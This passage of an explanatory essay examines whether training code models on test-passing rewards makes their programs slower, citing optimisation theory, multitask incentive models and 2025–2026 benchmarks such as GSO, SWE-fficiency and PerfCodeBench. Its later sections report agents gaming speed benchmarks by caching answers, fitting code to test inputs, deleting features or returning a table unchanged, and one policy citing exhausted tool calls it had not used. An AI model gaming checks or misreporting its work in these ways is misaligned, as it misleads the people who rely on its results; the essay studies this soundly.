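Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off because, by the first theorem, it drives omitted attributes to their minimum. The condition holds if the starting state is (3, 3), where true utility is 6 and no feasible state with y = 0 exceeds 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

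A time limit in the tests sets a floor on speed. If the limit is two seconds, the worst outcome the theory predicts is that the model's correct programs all finish just within it. Whether this would be worse than the starting policy depends on how fast that policy's programs were and how much the extra passing programs are worth. A test suite sets no such floor for readability, though there may be a natural one if very tangled code becomes too hard for the model itself to get right.

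Giving up an omitted quality completely can even be the right choice. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Setting x = 0 and y = 5 maximises both the proxy and true utility. Someone who needs a correct answer once and will then delete the program may have similar preferences, with clean design as x and correctness as y.

### Paying for one task out of two

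Economists had studied the same problem in people. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, if a school pays teachers according to their pupils' scores in tests of basic skills, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

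Their model has no fixed budget. Effort has a cost to the employee, and the result depends on whether working harder at one task makes the other more costly or less. A small version shows how this works. Let t₁ be effort on the measured task, t₂ effort on the unmeasured one, and let the employee's cost be

½t₁² + ½t₂² + γt₁t₂ − (1 + γ)(t₁ + t₂), with γ between −1 and 1.

The last term represents the satisfaction that the employee gets from doing some work. Without any bonus, the employee chooses one unit of each task, because the cost is lowest there. If the employer pays a bonus of w for each unit of the measured task, the employee's best choice becomes

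t₁ = 1 + w / (1 − γ²), t₂ = 1 − γw / (1 − γ²).

The bonus always raises effort on the measured task, but its effect on the other task has the opposite sign to γ. With a bonus of 0.75:

| How the tasks interact | γ | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (substitutes) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| They are independent | 0 | 1.75 | 1 |
| They help each other (complements) | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

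Doubling the bonus to 1.5 drives unmeasured effort to zero if the tasks compete, but if they are complements, a bonus for the measured task alone also increases effort on the unmeasured one. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that strong bonuses can do harm when tasks compete. In their most extreme case, the employee cares only about total effort and the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

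The employee's unpaid unit of effort resembles the habits that a starting policy brings from pretraining. What counts as effort for a code model is less obvious, because it doesn't get tired. But its answers have a maximum length, its network has limited capacity, and a complicated algorithm gives it more chances to make a mistake.

The sign of γ therefore probably differs from task to task. For the duplicate checker, the version with a set is shorter than the nested loops and at least as easy to get right, so speed and correctness hardly compete. They may compete strongly when the fast solution needs an intricate data structure. Good architecture could complement correctness in a long project, since a model that has to change a business rule is more likely to succeed if the rule exists in one place instead of nine. The reward reflects that benefit only if training includes the later change.

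### Objections to the claim about extremes

Deep learning looks like a counterexample. Training adjusts billions of parameters to reduce a single measure of error, yet most of them never reach extreme values. In the theoretical limit of very wide networks, under a common way of setting them up, the average parameter barely changes.

However, the variables that matter for Russell's claim here are properties of the program, such as its running time, rather than the network's parameters. Nobody cares about the value of an individual weight, and tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the code the network produces. The objection does have some force against the theorems, because they describe the best feasible state, and training, which makes limited changes to an existing network, may stop long before reaching it.

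A related objection is that training a system towards a goal doesn't give the system that goal. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, intensively to predict text, but there is no sign that GPT-3 would choose to read the most predictable text if it could. This is a good reason to doubt that a code model wants to pass tests. But a quality can suffer even if the model wants nothing. In the earlier example, brute force displaced the efficient method because it passed more often. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the model is a scheming optimiser much more than it weakens a prediction about the average program.

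The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection to Russell's claim. It argues that an optimiser would push omitted variables to extremes only if it understood its environment perfectly. A very intelligent machine that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would know that its understanding of the universe might be wrong, so it would hesitate to do anything irreversible and would put learning and self-preservation first.

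A commenter replied that Russell's claim follows directly from optimisation theory and that the post hadn't considered whether the search for knowledge might lead to extremes. Another pointed out that a machine might want a decent share of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope. The post's author answered that textbook optimisation lets you set the variables to any value at any time, whereas real actions can make other states permanently unreachable, so an agent that doesn't know the consequences should keep its options open. The author offers no proof and concedes that the argument probably doesn't make human survival more likely.

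This kind of caution depends on there being later rewards to protect. In RLVR on separate coding problems, the model is rewarded when the tests finish, and the next problem doesn't build on its earlier code, so it gains nothing by keeping that code easy to change. According to the post, caution should be more likely when training gives more weight to distant rewards.

Uncertainty about the tests is more relevant to code, and it can favour fast code. In the example of brute force and the efficient method, suppose the model has no information about which tests will be used. Brute force then passes with probability 0.5 − 0.45p, where p is the chance of large tests, and the efficient method passes with probability 0.2. The efficient method is more likely to pass once p exceeds two-thirds. Below that, even a model that chose according to these exact odds would use brute force.

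### What separates neglect from sacrifice

The main requirement for a sacrifice is a tight shared budget, which can be tested for. If a model writes faster programs when the prompt asks for them, and they pass just as often, then speed was not competing with correctness on those tasks, and the slow programs were a result of neglect. If the faster programs fail more often, the two may be competing, or the model may have had too little practice at writing fast code.

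The correlation between a quality and the reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose a model working within the budget from the worked example produces three programs with (x, y) values of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Picking the program with the highest x also picks the one with the highest y, because the weaker programs waste budget that could have improved both. If the model also produces a fourth program at (4, 2), the same rule picks that one, and y falls from 3 to 2. A quality may therefore improve early in training, while the model is removing plain mistakes, and decline later. Neth likewise argues that when people choose a proxy because it happens to be correlated with something valuable, the correlation may vanish under optimisation pressure.

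We can't tell from the theorems how strong the pressure has to be before this happens, because they describe the long run. Neth notes that predicting the speed of the decline would require further assumptions about the path. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* proves that, at the start of that path, small enough gains in the proxy are also gains in true utility if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as people do. In the worked example, a model at x = 2 and y = 4 writes fast programs that often fail. A little more budget adds four times as much to x as to y, so moving resources from speed to correctness raises true utility from 6 to its maximum of 6.64, after which further moves lower it.

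The result also assumes that the machine is "efficient", meaning it never lowers an omitted attribute without a gain in the proxy. Without that assumption, the machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the machine off immediately. Training on code may not be efficient in this sense. In the softmax model of training without a KL penalty, the rarer of two passing programs becomes less likely even though this does not improve the pass rate. A quality can therefore get worse even when it does not compete with the proxy.

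Limiting how far the machine can move from its starting point is a more direct protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the worked example, holding y at 3 lets x rise to 3.58, which gives a true utility of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. A KL penalty is a less precise substitute, because it limits only the overall change in what the model writes.

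## Does training on correctness alone make programs slower?

The simplest test would be to time a model's programs on the same tasks before and after training on correctness alone. In two experiments from 2026 that come close to this, researchers trained copies of one model on different rewards and gave every copy the same problems, so differences between the copies must come from the reward or from chance. But comparing the copies with each other doesn't show whether any of them became slower than the original model.

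### Six levels of test strictness

Zheng and colleagues trained six policies, varying only which tests counted towards the pass/fail reward. For five of them, one for each k from 2 to 6, only tests with inputs shorter than 10^k characters counted. The sixth was trained on all the tests.

Their larger model was the 32-billion-parameter CWM, as it stood before reinforcement learning. The smaller was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 that they had fine-tuned themselves. They trained the larger model in three settings. With reasoning alone, it wrote out its reasoning and then a single program. With tool use, it could also run Python up to six times before submitting. In agentic coding, it had up to 72 turns to write files and run commands in a terminal.

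Every policy then attempted the same problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems graded easy, medium and hard, and this time all the tests counted. The tests ran in order of input size and stopped at the first failure, which determined the attempt's label. A resource-limit failure means the program exceeded the time or memory limit, a correctness failure means it gave a wrong answer or crashed, and a format error means the response contained no readable program.

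Zheng and colleagues used three random seeds for some runs of the 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning alone. The table gives the results after 6,000 training steps, with one standard deviation across seeds.

| Outcome | Trained on inputs up to 1,000 characters | Trained on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-limit failures, hard problems | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Correctness failures, hard problems | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |
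| Problems solved, whole benchmark | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |

The strict tests halved the number of programs that were too slow or used too much memory, but wrong answers became more common and the solve rate stayed the same. Under the full tests, a slow correct program and a fast wrong one both count as failures, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the solve rate. Someone with small inputs would still prefer the slow correct program.

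Correctness failures also replaced resource-limit failures on individual problems. On 43.7 per cent of the hard problems where the most loosely trained policy hit a resource limit, the most strictly trained policy failed on correctness instead.

### Were the slow programs really correct?

A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug that would have shown up later. To check, Zheng and colleagues reran every resource-limit failure with 100 times the time limit. Between 16 and 40 per cent of the programs then passed all the tests, depending on the setting and the training tests. If a program still ran out of time or memory, they used a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge several times whether its logic was right, and took the majority verdict. Across both checks, 5 to 32 per cent of the original resource-limit failures turned out to be correctness failures.

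The table below converts their reported percentages into counts. Each cell gives the count for the loosest tests, then the count for all the tests.

| Setting | Resource-limit failures | Passed with 100 times as long | Still resource-limit failures after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 153, 104 | 57, 36 | 126, 83 |
| Tool use | 140, 89 | 31, 32 | 133, 69 |
| Agentic coding | 139, 69 | 37, 19 | 111, 47 |

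The gap remains after the relabelling in all three settings, but the evidence for it is weaker for tool use. In that setting, the loosest and strictest training produced almost the same number of slow programs that passed when given more time. The gap comes from programs that still didn't finish, or that failed in some other way, and the evidence that their logic was correct comes from another model's assessment.

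Resource-limit failures fell each time the tests became stricter with tool use and agentic coding. But with reasoning alone, they stayed between 153 and 167 until the tests counted inputs longer than 100,000 characters, when they fell to 124 and then 104.

### When speed and correctness compete

The 32-billion-parameter model produced fewer slow programs but more wrong ones only on hard problems, while the smaller model already did so on medium ones. This fits the theory that improving one goal harms another only when both draw on a tight shared budget.

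A program that passes all the tests also passes every subset of them, so a perfect policy for the strictest reward would also be perfect for the loosest. The rewards compete when a problem is near the limit of what the model can solve.

Zheng and colleagues print two attempts at one problem that show how this happens. Horizontal bars fall through a grid, and the program must give the row where each bar stops. The loosely trained policy and the strictly trained policy both began with a fast method that processes each bar once, and both got the sample case wrong. The loosely trained policy eventually switched to simulating the fall step by step, which passed. The strictly trained policy used all six tool calls on variations of the fast method and submitted a version that had already failed the sample. The loosely trained policy solved the problem in all five of its attempts, while the strictly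 trained policy failed all five.

The other problem asks for the largest palindrome with n digits that is divisible by k, where n may be 100,000. Both policies started by counting down from the largest palindrome and found that this timed out on a large input. The strictly trained policy then worked out a method based on remainders that took less than a second, though it solved the problem in only one of five attempts. The loosely trained policy submitted the slow program anyway, giving "time constraints" as the reason. Zheng and colleagues say that it had exhausted its tool budget, but the transcript shows only three of the six calls.

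These two problems were selected, so they illustrate the pattern but do not measure it. In both, the policies tried similar ideas first but responded differently when those ideas failed.

Part of the competition may come from too little practice, which better training could fix. When Zheng and colleagues gave programs partial credit for each level of test they passed, the policy ended up with the same trade-off between slow and wrong programs. They had more success when they showed the model its failed program with a summary of the test results and trained it to write a better one. With reasoning alone, this reduced both kinds of failure on hard problems. It raised the solve rate on the whole benchmark to 62.6 per cent, against 61.2 per cent for a control that used the same extra sampling for fresh attempts. Gains elsewhere were smaller and less consistent, and Zheng and colleagues call the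 evidence exploratory.

### Extrapolating from loose to strict training

Because the policies in each setting share a starting point, one can subtract the weights of one from those of another. Zheng and colleagues combined a loosely trained policy and a strictly trained one as

θ_α = (1 − α) θ_loose + α θ_strict,

where θ stands for all the weights. Setting α = 0 gives the loose policy and α = 1 the strict one. Values in between mix the two, and values above 1 continue in the same direction. If a weight is 0.10 in the loose policy and 0.12 in the strict one, α = 2 sets it to 0.14.

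The mixed policies reproduced the trade-off without a separate training run at each level. Beyond α = 1, resource-limit failures kept falling and correctness failures kept rising, while the solve rate stayed nearly flat up to about α = 1.5. Despite the flat average, 47 per cent of the hard problems were solvable at some values of α but not others. At more extreme values of α, the model ran out of tokens more often before producing a program.

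Zheng and colleagues then timed correct programs from the strict policy and the extrapolated policy at α = 2. They used the 141 medium and hard problems that both policies solved, and ran the programs on the five largest tests for each. The extrapolated policy's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (geometric mean, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27), and 1.30 times as fast where the strict policy's program took more than a second. Using a language model to compare the programs, they attributed 48 per cent of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures and 33 per cent to faster input and output or other constant factors.

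Both policies solved all of these problems, so the speed-up can't come from a change in which problems they solved. This means training on the full tests left room for faster programs, as expected from a reward that doesn't count any improvement within the time limit. But the comparison is between the extrapolated policy and the strict one, so it doesn't measure how much loose training slows programs down.

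### Slower than before, or only not faster?

We can't say that loose training slows code without knowing how often the starting model hit a resource limit on hard problems. If the starting rate was 12 per cent, loose training made it worse by raising it to 17.3 per cent. If it was 25 per cent, both kinds of training reduced these failures, and strict training reduced them more.

Zheng and colleagues report that all six policies had similar rates of both kinds of failure after 400 training steps, and that by step 3,600 the rates had spread out in order of test strictness. This confirms that the reward caused the separation. But they report no failure rates for the starting model, so we can't tell whether the policies trained with looser tests got worse, those trained with stricter tests got better, or both.

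Even knowing how often the starting model's programs exceeded resource limits wouldn't be enough to show whether training made programs slower. The tests run from small to large and stop at the first failure, so a program that gets a small case wrong never reaches the inputs that would show it is slow. When training fixes such bugs, more programs reach the large tests, and resource-limit failures may rise even if the model's algorithms are no slower.

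The tool-use runs started from a model that had been trained to imitate successful attempts from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. In that round, a correct program earned 1 if the model had tested it on large inputs and at most 0.5 otherwise, so the starting model may have paid more attention to speed than usual. If loose training made its programs slower, it could be because the model lost a habit it had recently been taught, which an ordinary model might not have had.

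### Weak tests in ordinary training data

The sweep weakened the tests on purpose, but existing test collections can also be weak. Zheng and colleagues also trained a policy on the original CodeContests, which has more tests than the collection in their main experiment but few large inputs. That policy hit resource limits on 28.9 per cent of hard problems, compared with 15.8 per cent for a policy trained on the main collection. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports that the original CodeContests tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, which is too short to distinguish fast programs from slow ones reliably.

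In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues call a correct but slow program that passes weak tests a "slow positive". They argue that slow positives corrupt the reward, as do false positives, which are wrong programs that pass. About 40 per cent of the problems in TACO, another collection of contest problems, had five tests or fewer.

To fix this, they have a language model write a program that generates inputs within each problem's stated limits, and they run a known solution to get the right answers. They then cut the tests to about 20 per problem, always keeping the longest inputs, which are most likely to reveal a slow algorithm. Training on these tests instead of TACO's originals raised the LiveCodeBench solve rates of four 7-billion-parameter models by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

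The improvement may have little to do with speed. With the best generator, the reduced set of tests caught 95 per cent of wrong programs, compared with 89 per cent for the original tests, so the reward also became a better measure of correctness. Ye and colleagues' argument about slow positives is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they don't count the slow positives separately or report how fast the trained models' programs run.

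### A reward for closing the speed gap

In *RLPF* (reinforcement learning from performance feedback), Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared a correctness-only reward with one that also measures speed. They used PerfCodeBench, a set of 1,854 tasks in six programming languages. The tasks include reading records and adding up columns of data, and each comes with a working baseline program, a faster version by an expert, and tests.

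The prompt shows each model in the comparison the baseline and asks for a correct replacement that runs as fast as possible. A slow answer therefore can't be explained by the prompt failing to ask for speed.

Let T_b be the baseline's running time, T_r the expert version's and T_c the model's. A correct program's main score is the share of the gap between baseline and expert that it closes,

G = (T_b − T_c) / (T_b − T_r),

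with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The program earns a bonus of 0.16 if it beats the baseline and another 0.10 if it is at least as fast as the expert's. Programs that fail are ranked by how far they get.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the answer | −0.05 |
| Program does not compile | 0 |
| Program crashes | 0.05 |
| Program gives a wrong output | 0.10 |
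| Correct, but no faster than the baseline | 0.15 |
| Correct and faster than the baseline | 0.16 + G |
| Correct and at least as fast as the expert's | 1.26 |

If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, a correct program that takes 4 seconds closes three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.91. A correct program that takes 12 seconds scores 0.15, which is more than any failed program scores.

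The steps for failed programs matter because GRPO provides no training signal when every program in a group gets the same reward. The starting model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 34 of the 306 test tasks, so under a pass/fail reward many of its early groups would have contained no successes. Partial credit lets training favour a program that compiles over one that doesn't.

Jing and colleagues trained copies of the model on 1,413 tasks with different rewards and tested them on the other 306, which came from different task families. They rewarded the correctness-only copy for passing the tests, with no partial credit. The reward for a third copy kept the speed terms but dropped the partial credit.

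| Model | Correct | Faster than baseline | Correct but no faster | Slow share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 (11.1%) | 25 (8.2%) | 9 | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 153 (50.0%) | 97 (31.7%) | 56 | 36.6% |
| Speed terms, no partial credit | 121 (39.5%) | 95 (31.0%) | 26 | 21.5% |
| Full RLPF reward | 167 (54.6%) | 142 (46.4%) | 25 | 15.0% |

The model trained on the full reward and the one trained on correctness alone wrote similar numbers of correct programs, but the correctness-only model's correct programs were more than twice as likely to be no faster than the baseline. Both models solved the same 133 tasks, while the full-reward model alone solved another 34 and the correctness-only model alone solved another 20.

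The difference in tasks can explain only part of the gap. Even if the correctness-only model's solutions to all 20 lost tasks were slow, it would still have at least 36 slow programs among the 133 shared tasks, compared with at most 25 for the model trained with the full reward. The rest of the gap must come from the reward or from luck in training.

The differences between rewards could be luck, since each reward had only one training run with one seed. Removing the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert cut the number of correct programs from 167 to 122, a surprisingly large effect for such a small term. Jing and colleagues accept that their results can't establish that every part of the reward is necessary. A further run with the whole reward is somewhat reassuring, as it produced 154 correct programs, of which 131 beat the baseline. Its target times came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on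 the tasks GPT-5.4 had solved, and from the experts on the rest.

The full reward also adds two things to the correctness-only reward, speed terms and partial credit, so the version without partial credit is a closer comparison. The model trained on that version had a lower slow share than the correctness-only model, but it solved 32 fewer tasks and produced about as many fast programs (95, against 97 for the correctness-only model). In that run, rewarding speed reduced the number of slow correct programs without increasing the number of fast ones.

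### Did correctness-only training make the code worse?

The slow share rose from 26.5 per cent in the starting model to 36.6 per cent after correctness-only training, but the numbers don't support the conclusion that the model learned to write slower code.

The starting figure comes from nine slow programs out of 34. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from about 15 to 43 per cent, which includes 36.6. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Wilson's method assumes that the tasks are independent. Some test families contain 16 or more similar tasks, and a model that solves one often solves them all.

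A change in the mix of tasks is a bigger problem. The 34 tasks the starting model solved were probably among the easier ones, while the trained model's 153 must include at least 119 that the starting model had failed. Suppose the trained model still solved the original 34 with equally fast programs, nine of which were slow. The other 47 slow programs would then be among the 119 new tasks, a slow share of 39 per cent. The overall share would rise to 36.6 per cent even though no program had become slower.

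Over all 306 tasks, correctness-only training raised the number of programs that beat the baseline from 25 to 97. The number of correct programs that did not beat it also rose, from 9 to 56. The starting model had beaten the baseline on only 25 tasks, so at least 31 of those 56 programs were for tasks it had either failed or solved slowly. It had solved only 34 tasks in total, so at least 22 of the 56 were for tasks it had failed, where a slow program that works is an improvement.

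Some of the slow programs may also be close copies of the baseline. The prompt contains the baseline's source code, and a correctness-only reward gives a full score to an unchanged copy, which runs no faster than the original apart from timing noise. That would be a clear case of neglect, since the model would be ignoring the request for speed, which its reward didn't measure. But it wouldn't mean that training had taught the model slower methods.

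A better test compares running times only on problems that a model solves both before and after training. Jing and colleagues did this on a second benchmark, EffiBench-X, where programs from the model trained with the full reward ran 3.9 per cent faster on average than the starting model's. They also report this comparison for four other versions of the reward, all including speed, but not for the correctness-only model.

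### Speed before and after preference training

*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports speed scores before and after a different kind of correctness training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Unlike RLVR, it learns from a fixed collection of answers. In one version, every pair contained a correct program and an incorrect one, so speed did not affect which was preferred. The researchers also trained the model to imitate the fastest correct program it had written for each problem.

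The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder. Two benchmarks, EvalPerf and the harder Mercury, measured the speed of its programs, with higher scores for faster code.

| Training | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf solved | Mercury speed | Mercury solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.60 | 77.50% | 74.80 | 77.20% |
| DPO on correctness alone | 84.60 | 87.20% | 71.45 | 87.11% |
| Imitating the fastest correct programs | 77.85 | 79.19% | 66.36 | 83.20% |

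Preference training on correctness raised the speed score on the easier benchmark and lowered it on the harder one. Imitation training lowered the Mercury score much further, even though the model imitated only the fastest correct programs available.

Feng and colleagues suggest that on hard problems the few correct programs a model writes are often brute force, so even the fastest of them may be slow. Their model solved 81 per cent of the simpler training problems but only 63 per cent of those from LeetCode, a programming practice site that is also the source of Mercury's problems. Their suggestion matches the earlier calculation, in which keeping only the passing programs favours brute force if brute force passes more often. On easier problems, correct programs may tend to be faster than incorrect ones, and keeping only those that pass would then raise the average speed.

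The mix of solved problems changed here too, so newly solved and harder problems may explain part of the fall in the Mercury score. The drop of about three points after preference training is also small enough that repeating the experiment with other seeds could change it.

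## How fast is the code that current models write?

Few people write software with the models in those experiments. For widely used models, the best evidence comes from benchmarks in which a model must speed up a slow program. The prompt specifies speed, so vague instructions can't explain a slow answer. Reinforcement learning might, but these benchmarks can't isolate its effect because they test only the finished models, not versions from before reinforcement learning.

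### Scoring a program against an expert's

Some programs could run a hundred times faster and others are already nearly as fast as possible, so a raw speedup is a poor measure of how well a model did. Three recent benchmarks therefore compare the model's version with both the original program and a version written by a human expert.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, collected 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. In each case a developer had once made the library faster. The model works as an agent on the library as it stood before that change. It gets a script that runs slowly, and must edit the library so that the script speeds up and the library's own tests still pass. Its score on the task is

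speedup ratio = model's speedup / expert's speedup.

*GSO*, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues, has 102 similar tasks from 10 codebases, and about 60 per cent of the tasks need changes outside Python. It grades each task pass or fail, and the agent passes if the code stays correct and achieves at least 95 per cent of the expert's speedup. The prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, includes an instruction not to tune the code to the example's specific inputs.

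*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the source of RLPF's training tasks, uses single programs instead of whole libraries. It scores each replacement by the share of the gap to the expert's version that it closes. This score is also the main term in the RLPF reward.

The three scores can differ widely for the same program. Suppose the original takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, a speedup of 5.

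| Model's version | Gap closed (PerfCodeBench) | Speedup ratio (SWE-fficiency) | GSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the tests | 0 | 0.20 | Fail |
| Correct, 10 seconds | 0 | 0.20 | Fail |
| Correct, 4 seconds | 0.75 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Correct, 2.1 seconds | 0.99 | 0.95 | Pass |
| Correct, 1 second | 1 | 2.00 | Pass |

In this example, a speedup ratio of 0.20 means no improvement, rather than a fifth of the expert's improvement. An unchanged program has a speedup of 1, which is a fifth of the expert's 5, and SWE-fficiency scores a patch that breaks the tests as if the agent had changed nothing.

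### Why timing is noisy

A program rarely takes exactly the same time twice, because it shares the processor and memory with other work on the machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* cites an earlier benchmark, PIE, which recorded a speedup of 1.91 between two identical pieces of code. The paper's own test reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, and ranked them by speed against a fixed set of human solutions. A program's rank moved by 41 percentage points on average.

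Timing disturbances distort measurements of short programs most. A 20-millisecond disturbance adds 23 per cent to the running time of the average test in the original CodeContests, but less than half a per cent to that of SWE-fficiency's average workload, which takes 4.47 seconds.

Ma and colleagues also gave each test run its own processor cores and share of memory, and they kept a task only if the expert's improvement was more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements. When they repeated the timing, the overall speedup ratios varied by less than 0.5 per cent. PerfCodeBench uses the median of repeated runs, though Jing and colleagues warn that results still depend on hardware and compiler.

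Scoring against an expert also helps to compare results from different machines. If a slower computer doubles the running time of the original, the expert's version and the model's version, none of the three scores changes. In practice the slowdown is less even, since a program limited by memory may slow down more than one limited by arithmetic.

### A low average that hides many wins

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* opens with a result from SWE-fficiency in which Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes correct patches 81 per cent of the time but captures only 4.1 per cent of the expert speedup. Ma and colleagues' 2026 conference paper reports the same correctness rate but a speedup ratio of 0.116. The 4.1 per cent figure may come from an earlier version of that paper. The 2026 version gives two scores for GPT-5 Mini, 0.019 in the text and 0.039 in a table, which suggests that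 Ma and colleagues revised their results at some point.

| Model | Speedup ratio | Breaks tests | Correct, slower than original | Correct, between original and expert | Correct, faster than expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.225 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.116 | 19% | 5% | 44% | 33% |
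| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half of the tasks, but its overall ratio is only 0.148 because Ma and colleagues average the ratios with a harmonic mean. This divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/ratio, which very low ratios dominate. For example, two tasks with ratios of 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of about 0.5 but a harmonic mean of about 0.02.

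The effect can be extreme on this benchmark, because the expert's version of at least one task was 249,000 times as fast as the original. Ma and colleagues limit this by treating any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. Even so, an agent that matched the expert on the other 497 tasks but left that one unchanged would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. An agent that breaks the tests on a task where the expert's speedup was 2.64, the benchmark's harmonic average, scores 0.38 on that task, which is higher than the best model's overall result.

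The overall ratio therefore mostly measures how often a model misses a very large speedup. This is useful because users would notice those cases most, but it misrepresents the typical task. Agents did about as well as experts on short workloads with small possible speedups, and fell behind on long workloads where large speedups were possible.

It also makes the ranking less secure than the precise timing suggests. Ma and colleagues argue that, because repeated timings agree closely, differences between models reflect real ability. But each model attempted each task only once, and a second attempt might produce a different patch. If GPT-5.2 had matched the expert on just one task, where its ratio was 0.005, it would have overtaken GPT-5.

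A newer score is higher but less certain. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page, updated in June 2026, lists MiniMax M3 at 0.348. MiniMax reported this score itself, and LLM Stats has no verified results for the benchmark.

Some of the wins over experts are also suspect. Ma and colleagues found patches that relied on details of the test workload, such as the exact shape of an array, and would lose their advantage if the input changed slightly. In one case an agent made a pandas operation fast by returning the table unchanged. The experts also weren't optimising for speed alone. For one pandas function, the developer's tidy change gave a speedup of 1.38, while GPT-5 Mini's gave 1.98 but depended on a special case that Ma and colleagues consider harder to maintain.

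### From under 5 per cent to 44 per cent on GSO

GSO's pass mark makes its scores easier to read. When the benchmark came out in May 2025, no model passed 5 per cent of the tasks on a first attempt. Later that year Claude Opus 4.5 became the first to reach 25 per cent, according to GSO (2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which compiles the benchmark's official reports, has these results for later models:

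| Model | Tasks passed on a first attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% |

With only 102 tasks, the ranking of the top models is unreliable. The best score corresponds to 45 passes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 54 per cent. The rise in scores since 2025 is still far too large to be chance. The list doesn't include some newer models.

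A patch that crashes fails on GSO, but so does a correct patch that achieves 90 per cent of the expert's speedup. So a score of 44 per cent doesn't mean that the other 56 per cent of patches were slow.

The larger worry is that some patches pass by gaming the benchmark. Shetty and Jain (2025) used GPT-5 to compare each patch with the expert's and classify it, by majority vote over several runs, as a real speedup or as gaming. They tuned this detector by checking hundreds of its classifications by hand. On average, it classified 30 per cent of a model's attempts as gaming, and more than half of those, 18 per cent of all attempts, passed the correctness tests. Agents gamed the benchmark by storing answers from earlier calls, fitting the code to the test inputs or deleting slow features.

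Many of these tricks didn't speed up the code enough to reach the 95 per cent threshold, so they inflate GSO's scores less than the 18 per cent suggests. GSO's leaderboard now has a separate column for scores that exclude the passes its detector rejects. Stanford AIMS Lab doesn't say whether its figures include that correction.

This gaming complicates the idea that models neglect speed. The agents were trying to get good measured times, and some of them sacrificed the program's correct behaviour to do so. When speed is the goal, models neglect whatever the correctness tests don't cover.

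### How often correct programs are slow

PerfCodeBench separates programs that don't work from programs that work but are slow. In their RLPF paper, Jing and colleagues also report results for leading models on the same 306 test tasks.

| Model | Correct | Faster than the original | At least as fast as the expert's | Slow share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 63.1% | 50.7% | 19.2% |
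| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.6% | 39.9% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 55.6% | 49.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.6% | 30.1% | 23.2% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.4 matched or beat the expert on 155 tasks and fell short on 151. Its program was wrong on 67 of those, correct but no faster than the original on 46, and faster than the original but slower than the expert's on 38. Wrong programs were the most common reason it fell short, even though the benchmark is about speed. Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern more strongly, with 107 wrong programs and 35 that were correct but no faster.

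These slow shares, from 13 to 19 per cent, are much closer to the 15 per cent of the Qwen model trained on the full RLPF reward than to the 37 per cent of its correctness-only copy. This could mean that the laboratories already reward speed, but the leading models are also more capable in general, and a model that can solve a problem in more ways may produce a faster solution without any reward for speed.

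The share of correct programs that are slow also depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample. On all 1,854 tasks, Jing and colleagues found that 71.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's programs were correct and 66.7 per cent beat the original, so only about 6 per cent of its correct programs were slow, a third of the share on the test tasks.

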